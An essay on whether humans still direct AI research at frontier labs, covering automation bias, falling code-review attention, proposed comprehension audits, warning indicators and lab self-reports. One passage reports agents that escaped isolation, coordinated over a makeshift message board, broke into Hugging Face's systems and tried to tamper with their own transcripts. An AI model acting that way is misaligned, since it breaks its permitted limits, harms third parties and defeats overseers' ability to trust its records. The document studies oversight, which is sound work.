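Choosing first might also help people resist bad advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that measures which force people to think for themselves reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations of the AI's advice did. People who already enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence.

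According to earlier research reviewed in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), experts who decide first are less likely to use an AI's advice, even when the AI is more accurate than they are. This matters more now that the best models can outdo experts at choosing experiments on some small problems. A lab that made its researchers choose first every time might get more human direction but worse experiments. Using the test on a random sample would reduce that risk and still show whether the researchers have views of their own.

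A lab could also mix in proposals that experienced researchers have already judged to be weak, such as an experiment with no comparison group. The lab would cancel any approved ones before they used computing power. If the lead rejects 4 per cent of ordinary proposals and 5 per cent of the planted ones, she isn't distinguishing between them. If she instead rejects 80 per cent of the planted ones, her high acceptance rate for ordinary proposals probably means that the model's proposals are good.

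*EduPanel* (2026) describes a test of this kind for an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct outputs, so they were exercising judgement. But they often kept their own ratings unchanged even when they disagreed with the AI. They revised 21 per cent of their ratings where the AI was wrong, and 17 per cent where it was right. A lab running such a test would therefore need to record whether the lead stopped the weak proposal, because she might have doubts and approve it anyway.

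The planted proposals would also have to look good. In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. People readily spotted faults that made the automatic checks fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and were still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. A badly chosen experiment is more like faulty code that passes the checks, because it usually runs without errors and produces a plausible graph.

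Convincing fakes take skilled people time to write, and staff may resent them. A lab could plant only a few, so the results for any one person would be imprecise. Other measures take less work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a written reason for agreeing with an AI as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements for signs of rubber-stamping. The written reason would help only if the person wrote it, and a busy approver might ask the model to write it instead.

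### As many reviews, fewer comments

Public software projects provide rare data on how sign-offs change as the workload grows. When a programmer proposes a change to a project's code, a colleague normally reviews it and may comment on particular lines. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) collected records of these reviews from the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before programming agents were in use, with the nine months to June 2026.

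For changes with no detectable AI involvement, the share reviewed by somebody other than the author stayed near 80 per cent. But the number of comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell from about 4 in early 2024 to about 1.8 by June 2026, or 46 per cent of the earlier level. For changes with detected AI use, it fell to about 1.4, or 36 per cent of the same early 2024 level.

Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor went from submitting about 6,300 lines of code a quarter to about 17,700. At the average comment rates, that contributor would have received about 25 comments a quarter in 2024 and between 25 and 32 in 2026. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average and assumes that somebody reviewed all the code. It suggests that reviewers comment about as much as before, but on nearly three times as much code.

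People reviewed changes with detected AI use less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But this gap depends on how much weight each project gets. Counting every change equally gives the most weight to the projects with the most changes. Weighting each project by its number of core contributors makes the gap disappear, as the figures for two months show.

| Month | Method of averaging | Reviewed, no AI detected | Reviewed, AI detected |
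|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Every change counts equally | 79.8% | 61.9% |
| February 2026 | Projects weighted by core contributors | 76.3% | 74.6% |
| March 2026 | Every change counts equally | 79.1% | 72.4% |
| March 2026 | Projects weighted by core contributors | 76.2% | 77.1% |

The gap therefore seems to come from projects with many changes per contributor. The data don't show that reviewers are generally more lenient with AI-written code.

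The decline is clearer for 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in one quarter. Their share of all accepted changes rose from 4.7 to 15.2 per cent, while the share of their changes that a person reviewed fell from about half to less than 30 per cent. Among projects active throughout the period, the review rate fell less, to a typical 40 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone, so some may belong to people using ordinary automation instead of AI.

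Fewer comments don't prove that people are paying less attention. Reviewers may have less to say about tidy code, or an AI reviewer may have caught the small mistakes first. The comparison between AI and non-AI changes is also imprecise, because many AI tools leave no trace. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of AI in only 17 per cent of changes by mid-2026, and they treat this as a minimum.

The larger problem is that frontier labs have different tools, deadlines and rules for approving code than open-source projects do. No lab has published equivalent figures, but Bodkin and colleagues quote individual staff. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and that human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven research. His account may not represent the whole company, but it fits the open-source trend.

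Code review is also mostly a check on execution. Nobody has comparable data for sign-offs on research plans, which can't be measured in comments per line. A lab could instead record how often approvers opened the underlying results, how long they looked at them and whether an AI helped them review the results.

### What reliance does to understanding

An approver can judge only work she understands, and relying on AI can make new work harder to understand. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

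InfoQ (2026) reports that people with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and those without it 67 per cent. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them. People with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

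Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most people who had the assistant into six groups by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
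| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

In the table, the two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked about it scored 86 per cent, while the four who had it write the code and moved on scored 39 per cent. Both groups submitted AI-written code, so a log of what they accepted would look almost the same, and we could learn little from it about what they understood. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the approach may not have caused the difference in scores.

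The trial lasted about an hour and tested whether people learned something new, so it doesn't show that experienced researchers lose skills they already have. But AI research keeps producing new methods, and a research lead who has agents try all of them may never learn how they work. Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant from 2024, and they expect people to learn even less from agents, because users of a chat assistant at least have to think about what to ask.

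People might try harder to understand if they knew they would have to answer for the result. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier, Skitka, Burdick and Heers, in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), the same team found that people in a simulated cockpit were less prone to the bias if they saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance.

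Holding people accountable may not make them feel accountable. In an experiment with airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots, but this had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers analysed the results afterwards, they found that pilots who felt accountable had double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. If so, a lab can't count on a new rule to make its staff more careful.

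The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected signals that had been absent. A research lead who says she looked at the transcripts before approving a method may sincerely believe this and be mistaken, so anyone checking her account would also need records from the time.

### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through a comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent examiners without help from AI. If they can't, the lab pauses whatever depends on that research. The proposal adds a procedure and consequences to an idea from Lin and others, who argued in 2026 that oversight becomes empty below some minimum level of understanding, and that unaided tests could check whether people meet it.

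The auditors first learn how the lab works. They then follow its experiments, code changes and computing use, and choose contributions to audit. A contribution is a piece of work that changes the lab's products or beliefs, such as a completed experiment and its conclusions. It may include hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it. The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a sudden rise in output with little review. They study the code, results and decision records before telling the team about the audit, so the team has too little time to learn what it should already have known.

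The examination resembles the oral defence of a doctoral thesis and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Team members can use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. The auditors ask what the team did, why, and how the work could fail, and follow up on vague answers. Someone on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, but no one has to know everything. The auditors want to know what the team understood when it approved the work, so team members have to disclose anything they learned later.

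The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, including the reasons for its decisions. It also needs to know the findings and analysis well. It doesn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

In a fictional example from Bodkin and colleagues, a team has built a system that scores training runs and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The lead explains the design well and says that the system ignores runs that stop early. Asked to show where this happens, a colleague opens the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the finished runs. A run that stopped early could therefore have won, and nobody in the room knows whether one ever did. The team fails, although colleagues had reviewed every change to the code. In the note-keeping project,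 an auditor might similarly have asked how the test treats an agent that copies an instruction and then ignores it, and the lead couldn't have answered.

The auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas and sets a deadline for closing them. After a fail, the lab can't release any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release systems, and the lab must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions normally stay in place during the appeal. The lab may not discipline individuals for failing.

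A team could pass such an audit with an experiment that a model had proposed and designed, if the team had studied it closely. The standard is also lenient on the evaluation of results. In another fictional case, an engineer leaves an odd result out of a report and admits being unable to justify the omission, but still passes because Bodkin and colleagues distinguish errors of scientific judgement from failures to understand. To learn about research direction, auditors could ask which alternatives the team considered, who proposed them, and what result would have made the team stop. They could easily add these questions to the part of the audit that covers research decisions.

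### How many audits would be enough

A lab can't examine every contribution, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits would be likely to find a problem. Suppose a share *p* of contributions would fail. One randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore

probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

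If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷ = 0.992). If failures are rarer, it takes more audits to have the same chance of finding one.

| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
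| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is a modest number for a large lab. But finding one failure doesn't show how common failures are, and passing every audit is only weak evidence that they are rare. If 16 per cent of contributions would fail, a lab would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 17 audits.

The formula also assumes that auditors notice every failure they examine. If they noticed only 60 per cent, a true failure rate of 25 per cent would look like 15 per cent, and 17 audits would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. Failures probably cluster, since a team that doesn't understand one experiment may not understand the next. Seventeen audits spread across a lab would then be more informative than 17 audits of two teams.

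### Objections to comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the audits don't ask too much, even if nobody really understands large AI models, because a team has to understand only what it built and did. Researchers could meet that standard when they wrote their own code, and if they can't meet it now, that is the problem the audits are meant to detect.

Teams might also cram for an audit or secretly use AI to answer questions. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions would make this harder. The ban on punishing individuals is meant to remove the motive, but part of it remains because a failure can still delay a release that colleagues have worked on for months, and they will know whose answers caused the delay. The lab can't remove that pressure completely, because the audits depend on it to be taken seriously.

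The same pressure could make researchers scapegoats for systems they had no chance to understand. Bodkin and colleagues reply that responsibility is collective and that the consequences fall on the organisation. This protects researchers in principle, but much depends on whether managers give them time to study what their agents produce, since an approver with 50 analyses to read each week may fail through no fault of her own.

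Competition is a harder problem, because a lab that pauses work its staff don't understand may fall behind one that doesn't, and so will be tempted to weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a lab's leaders also have reason to fear losing their grasp of the research, but accept that common rules, backed by an outside mandate, would be the strongest protection. Even then, auditors might not be independent enough to fail a lab.

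The most basic objection is that people may not need to understand the research if other AI systems can review it better. Bodkin and colleagues respond that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own, and they want human oversight to remain until somebody makes a strong case that a system is safe without it. This is a reasonable position on safety, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks tired human reviewers are the weaker safeguard. The argument for audits is simpler when a lab claims that people direct its research, because the lab can't support that claim with approvals from people who didn't understand what they approved.

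No lab has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months. It would take roughly 1,000 hours for auditors and 150 for lab staff, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. Two auditors would grade each team separately and should agree at least 90 per cent of the time. Failures in the pilot would not force the lab to stop anything.

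Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had missed the gaps. Planted cases could help here too. The lab could send a few people to be examined on projects they had only read about that week, without telling the auditors who they were. If those people passed as often as everyone else, passing would be weak evidence that someone understood their work.

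## Which signs would show that human direction is eroding?

A research director with capable staff lets them choose experiments, and sometimes whole problems, and still directs the department. So when a lab lets AI agents make the same choices, that alone doesn't show that people are losing control of the research.

### Delegation or erosion

A director who delegates can still explain what a project is for and why the lab chose it over the alternatives, and she can still redirect it for her own reasons or stop it. Human direction erodes when people lose these abilities without anyone deciding that they should.

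In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It also paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. This is better evidence of human control than a written policy because people actually stopped the work, but it doesn't show that they could have explained what the agents were doing beforehand.

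The comparison with human staff has a limit. Anthropic describes how its employees progress from fixing a broken export button, to finding out why a network slows down, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. If a director leaves that last decision to a senior colleague and loses touch, a person still sets the agenda and can explain it, but if she leaves it to an agent, perhaps nobody can explain it. Somebody on the staff therefore has to be able to explain, redirect and stop the agents' work, though it needn't be the director.

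Bodkin and colleagues quote a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny puts Anthropic at the third step, where people manage by exception, and says the company is pushing towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". A director could run a human department the same way, so whether human direction is eroding depends largely on who sets the rule for what counts as an exception. People who write that rule themselves have delegated the routine cases, but if a model picks which cases to raise, people may never see the decisions they would have wanted to change.

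### How AI could strengthen or weaken direction

AI can give people more control over research. According to Anthropic, running an experiment now takes so little human time that the question becomes which experiments are worth running. Researchers who no longer have to repair crashed jobs can spend that time deciding. AI tools can also help people check the work. Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that led to incidents on claude.ai.

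Chan and colleagues offer an analogy from programming. Programmers once wrote in assembly, a language very close to the machine's own. When they moved to higher-level languages, they gave up that detailed control but could write more complex software that still behaved roughly as they intended. Similarly, a researcher who stops writing training code might direct more research than before. The analogy is weaker for agents, because the programs that translate higher-level languages rarely make mistakes, while an agent has to interpret a vague request and may misinterpret it.

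One argument that AI weakens human direction is that it could produce more research than people can follow. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at research, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies employ thousands of people. If 3,000 human researchers had to follow 3 million automated ones, each person would have about 29 seconds per automated researcher in an eight-hour day.

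Fuller logs would help, provided they are accurate. In the incident behind OpenAI's July shutdown, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work on security tests in isolation. They instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that people who take less part in research could also lose the opportunity and expertise to find and fix problems. A lab can restore the opportunity within a week by requiring more reviews, but expertise takes much longer to rebuild. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". On such days, the employee could still stop the work but would have trouble explaining or redirecting it.

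Both cases are plausible, and the same lab could fit each at different times. The lab would need records to tell which one applied.

### Six indicators

The table below lists a leading and a lagging indicator for each kind of decision about research direction. The leading indicator should change before people lose much of their ability to direct the work, and the lagging indicator should change afterwards.

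| Decision | What the lab records | Worrying change | Harmless cause of the same change | Leads or lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Who first proposed each funded project | Models propose a growing share | Models propose small repairs that nobody had time for before | Leads |
| Agenda-setting | How many people take part in each major decision | The number falls | The lab has reorganised its teams | Lags |
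| Experiment choice | Computing power committed without prior human approval | Its share rises | The lab has more processors and has raised its approval limit to match | Leads |
| Experiment choice | How often people reverse a model's recommendation | Reversals become rare | The recommendations have improved | Lags |
| Evaluation of results | Who writes the success criteria | Models write more of them | Models reuse criteria that people wrote for earlier projects | Leads |
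| Evaluation of results | Defects that surface after the lab accepts a result | Defects become more common | The lab has become better at finding them | Lags |

The last column is a judgement, since no lab has published enough of this data to test it. The column matters because Chan and colleagues describe many of their fourteen metrics as lagging, and warn that a lab may be much less able to respond by the time such figures look worrying.

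It is hard to record who originated a project, because ideas often come out of a conversation. Chan, Winter and colleagues quote Google as reporting that it uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all its work on "research ideation". A lab could credit whoever first described a project in enough detail to start it, and add a category for cases where nobody can tell. It should also weight projects by the computing power they use, because otherwise small repairs could far outnumber a handful of large research projects. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

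For computing power, the lab would calculate

unapproved share = processor-hours in runs that no person approved in advance ÷ all processor-hours used for experiments.

In the invented lab from earlier sections, an agent tried forty versions of the note-keeping reward over a weekend, on eight processors each. If all forty ran for 48 hours, they used 15,360 processor-hours. The research lead then approved a run that used 500 processors for two weeks, or 168,000 processor-hours. The unapproved runs made up about 8 per cent of the total, but the agent had used them to narrow forty options to one. The unapproved share of processor-hours can therefore be low while agents make most of the choices. A rise is still informative, because it means that agents can commit more of the lab's computing before anyone looks.

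Who writes the success criteria is a useful early sign, because somebody has to write them before there is a result. If a model writes them, a person who later approves the result is applying the model's standard. The lab should record who wrote the first draft of the criteria and how much people changed it.

Reversals are the easiest of the six signs to misread. Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. The company treats this as evidence of better work, and Claude's success rate on those tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. But a session counts as a success only if Claude finished the task without needing corrections, so the two figures aren't independent evidence that the model improved. If staff had become less likely to notice mistakes,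 they would have made fewer corrections, and the success rate could have risen for that reason too.

### Why combinations are more informative

Each of the six changes has an innocent explanation, so a lab that watched only one would get many false alarms. A combination of changes can be more telling. Chan and colleagues, for example, would be significantly concerned if AI played a growing part in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work also increased.

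A lab might rely on AI more because the AI's work has improved, or find more defects in that work because people are checking more carefully. Either change could be harmless alone. If both happen at once, it is harder to believe that the work has improved, because better work should contain fewer defects, and the lab may be relying more on work that is getting worse.

A simple calculation shows how evidence can build up. Suppose human direction is eroding at one lab in ten. Erosion makes any given indicator worsen 80 per cent of the time, and harmless causes make it worsen at 20 per cent of the other labs. If *n* indicators worsen independently, then

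probability of erosion = (0.1 × 0.8ⁿ) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ).

If one indicator worsens, the probability that human direction is eroding rises from 10 to 31 per cent. If two worsen, it rises to 64 per cent, and if three worsen, to 88 per cent.

Real indicators aren't independent, so these figures are too high. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since its records began in January 2025. OpenAI links this to the use of agents, but adds that its computing power has also grown a lot. More computing power could also increase the number of runs below the approval limit and the number of results awaiting review, so three indicators would worsen for one harmless reason. It is better to look for pairs of indicators whose innocent explanations contradict each other, such as fewer reversals and more defects.

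### Four quarters in an invented lab

Suppose the invented lab requires a person to approve every run on more than 50 processors and follows this rule all year. Its other records change as follows.

| Indicator | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large runs approved by a person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Funded projects first proposed by a model | 10% | 25% | 45% | 70% |
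| Experimental computing power committed without prior approval | 5% | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Projects with success criteria written by a person | 95% | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| Model recommendations reversed | 18% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| Defects found within six weeks, per 100 accepted results | 4 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| People taking part in a typical major decision | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

In the second quarter, the lab has good reasons not to worry about most of the changes. It has just installed a better model, which could explain both the extra proposals and the drop in reversals. It has also added processors, so runs that use little compute make up more of the total. Defects haven't increased. But people wrote the success criteria for fewer projects, and a careful manager might ask why, since neither the new model nor the new processors required that.

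By the third quarter the explanation no longer fits. Reversals have halved since the second quarter, but defects have nearly doubled. The lab also started using a new tool for finding defects in the third quarter, so a manager suggests that the work is no worse and the tool is catching more. The lab runs the tool on a sample of first-quarter results and finds 5 defects per 100 instead of the original 4, so the change of tool accounts for only a small part of the rise to 7.

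The approval figure stays at 100 per cent throughout because it covers only runs that need approval. As agents do more in small runs, the figure describes a shrinking part of the research. If projects are of similar size and the approved runs have the same mix of origins as projects overall, the share of computing power that went to work people had both proposed and approved was

first quarter: 95% × 90% = 86%

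fourth quarter: 60% × 30% = 18%.

The indicators alone don't settle whether the lab has delegated or lost control. To find out, the lab could pick ten of the year's projects and ask the people who approved them to explain, without help from AI, why each one was worth doing and what result would have ended it. If they answer well for nine, the lab has probably delegated a great deal to models it has reason to trust, though it still has to deal with the defects. If they answer well for only two, they approved work they couldn't have redirected sensibly. The indicators are useful for deciding when to ask, and the lab could have asked in the second quarter, while a typical major decision still involved eight people.

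### Fewer people choosing

The last row of the table describes a different kind of change, in which humans would still choose the research direction but far fewer of them would take part. Three people who study the evidence and argue about it may direct research as fully as nine did.

Chan and colleagues discuss the risk that automation leaves control of AI in fewer hands, citing 2025 work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Concern about concentrated power also came up in six of the 25 interview transcripts from Field and colleagues. One professor they interviewed said researchers will "become irrelevant" when companies need fewer of them.

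A large staff can limit what a lab's leaders do, because if a project needs 200 researchers, some of them may object, refuse to work on it or tell outsiders. With three researchers and 10,000 agents, the leaders have to persuade only three people. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly argue that automating key government functions could reduce the human cooperation someone needs to seize power.

Informal contact may also decline. OpenAI's research teams have held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Several saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding the sessions, because agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting. That saves time, but researchers also learn about colleagues' experiments by helping with them, and they can't object to work they don't know about. An Anthropic employee described the small favours that Claude has replaced as lost chances for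 people to work together.

Counting the people in a meeting is a poor measure of concentration, since some may have no influence. A lab could instead use a formula that economists apply to market concentration. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the shares of the computing budget that each person controls, then

effective number of decision-makers = 1 ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²).

If ten people each control 10 per cent, the effective number is 10. If one controls 70 per cent and the other nine split the rest equally, it falls to 2, even though all ten still have budgets.

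OpenAI's published figures give a rough idea of how unevenly its staff use agents. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure builders as researchers, so some of the gap may reflect different jobs. The figures also leave out computing for experiments, which matters more for the research agenda.

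Concentrated decision-making doesn't always mean something has gone wrong. A few senior people have probably always made the largest decisions at most labs, and even a committee of twenty provides little check if it never rejects anything. The number of participants is most useful alongside a record of who could have blocked decisions and whether anyone ever did.

### Thresholds that measure something else

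A lab that tracks these indicators still has to decide when to act on them. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of such a metric would indicate excessive risk, and point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its published figures would trigger limits.

Labs have thresholds for AI research automation, but these mostly concern pace and capability. Anthropic's is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve. Cotra (2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes AI capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing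 power or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached this threshold.

Neither condition concerns who makes the decisions. A lab could cross the threshold by having agents write all the code, doubling its pace while people still chose every experiment. Another lab could let a model set its whole agenda and stay below the threshold, because it was short of processors or the model chose too badly to speed up progress.

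Pace does affect how much people can decide, however. Cotra estimates that to double overall progress without extra growth in computing power, a lab has to find algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, then

required increase in labour = (increase in the rate of improvements)²,

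or about four to nine times. Because easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, she puts the present figure at perhaps ten, with a lot of uncertainty. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. But their working day is no longer than before. Someone who used to make five decisions a day about experiments might now face fifty, and she would have to make them ten times as fast or leave most of them to agents. A doubling of pace is therefore a good reason to look for erosion, though it isn't evidence of it.

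Other companies' thresholds also don't measure whether humans direct the research. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement is a model that helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Researchers could have such assistants and remain in full control. Google DeepMind's framework recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development, whoever directs it.

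Under a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, as Kaplan describes it, labs would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a certain standard. However, pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code. Agents could get much better at choosing experiments, and take over more of the choices, without any change in the loss.

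### Would a red line help?

A lab or government could instead set a limit on the loss of human direction itself. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees about red lines, limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed. The interviewees were split, and even supporters of red lines saw difficulties.

It is hard to specify a good red line. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to prevent. A red line that requires human approval has this problem too. Bodkin and colleagues quote a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, under which an AI system could copy or improve itself only if people explicitly approved and helped. The invented lab could claim it met the approval part of this standard in all four quarters. Bodkin and colleagues argue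 that approval is meaningless if people don't understand what they are approving, but understanding is harder to write into a rule.

Interviewees also raised concerns about enforcement and timing. A researcher at a leading company thought it would be "a nightmare" to verify that labs were following the rules. Another warned that a threshold set too early could hold back useful work, while one set too late would be useless. A third expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without much happening. Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, which would let people respond as the technology developed.

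These objections are strongest if crossing the line leads to a ban. They are weaker if it only triggers a review, because a badly placed line then wastes only some staff time. If the invented lab had been required to hold a review once models proposed more than 40 per cent of its funded projects, it would have held one in the third quarter, when the figure jumped from 25 to 45 per cent. A limit of 30 per cent would have triggered a review in the same quarter, so the exact number would hardly have mattered. Without any limit, managers could have found a harmless explanation each quarter and carried on. A former researcher at a leading company called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which may be good enough for starting a review.

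A lab could hold a review when leading indicators worsen, and take stronger measures, such as suspending agents' permission to start runs, only when lagging indicators have worsened too. That would limit the disruption from false alarms without waiting for defects to accumulate. People could still game the limits, for instance by having a researcher put her name on a model's proposal. The review could also become a formality, especially if the reviewers had approved the projects themselves.

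IFP, a think tank, has proposed that policymakers specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and, after careful analysis, set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, policymakers would give it incentives to move resources to other uses, such as applying existing AI more widely. One of these activities could be research in which no person chose the experiments or wrote the success criteria.

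A threshold can prompt a lab to act before the evidence is complete, but work can then shift to models the threshold doesn't cover. On 7 August 2026, preliminary signs that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led the company to restrict it to more secure research environments. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent over the following week. But researchers reassigned the processors, and increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. A limit on unapproved computing power could have a similar result if it covered only a lab's largest models, because agents could still choose experiments on the smaller ones.

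## How reliable is a lab's account of itself?

Labs hold nearly all the records that could show whether humans are choosing less of the research direction, and they decide which to publish. No outsider seems to have published an audit of who sets research direction at a lab, so outsiders can't check a lab's account of it. They have checked a related claim, about how much AI speeds up a lab's research. METR reviewed Anthropic's statements on this in May 2026 and again in November. It agreed both times that the risk of catastrophe was low, but in May it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it thought it plausible that research had already sped up more than the company had told the public.

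### A survey of sixteen people

In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it couldn't yet do the job of an entry-level researcher. The model scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for those tests to show this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic summarised the answers in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

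METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the evaluators learned little from this. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same unanimous answer as sixteen who put it at 1 per cent.

Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them and reported that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. However, Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers. If four people had misread the question, two in each direction, correcting only the two worrying answers would make the survey more reassuring than the staff's real views, even if both corrections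 were right.

One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this person as a no. The wording was also leading, because the key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but didn't use it. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

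The same survey design could misrepresent who chooses experiments. Suppose a lab asks its researchers what share of their recent experiments an agent chose, and the lowest option is "less than half". A researcher whose agents chose 45 per cent would tick the same box as one who chose every experiment herself. If managers then talked only to the researchers who had ticked a higher box, some of those researchers would recall that they had approved the agent's choices and would lower their answers.

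METR also criticised Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because AI couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that progress could still speed up massively if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people stayed in charge of the overall direction. So even a reliable report that people direct the research wouldn't show that the research is safe.

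### Below two in public, about two in private

Benzinga (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, the level at which its safety policy calls for extra precautions. The company was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements.

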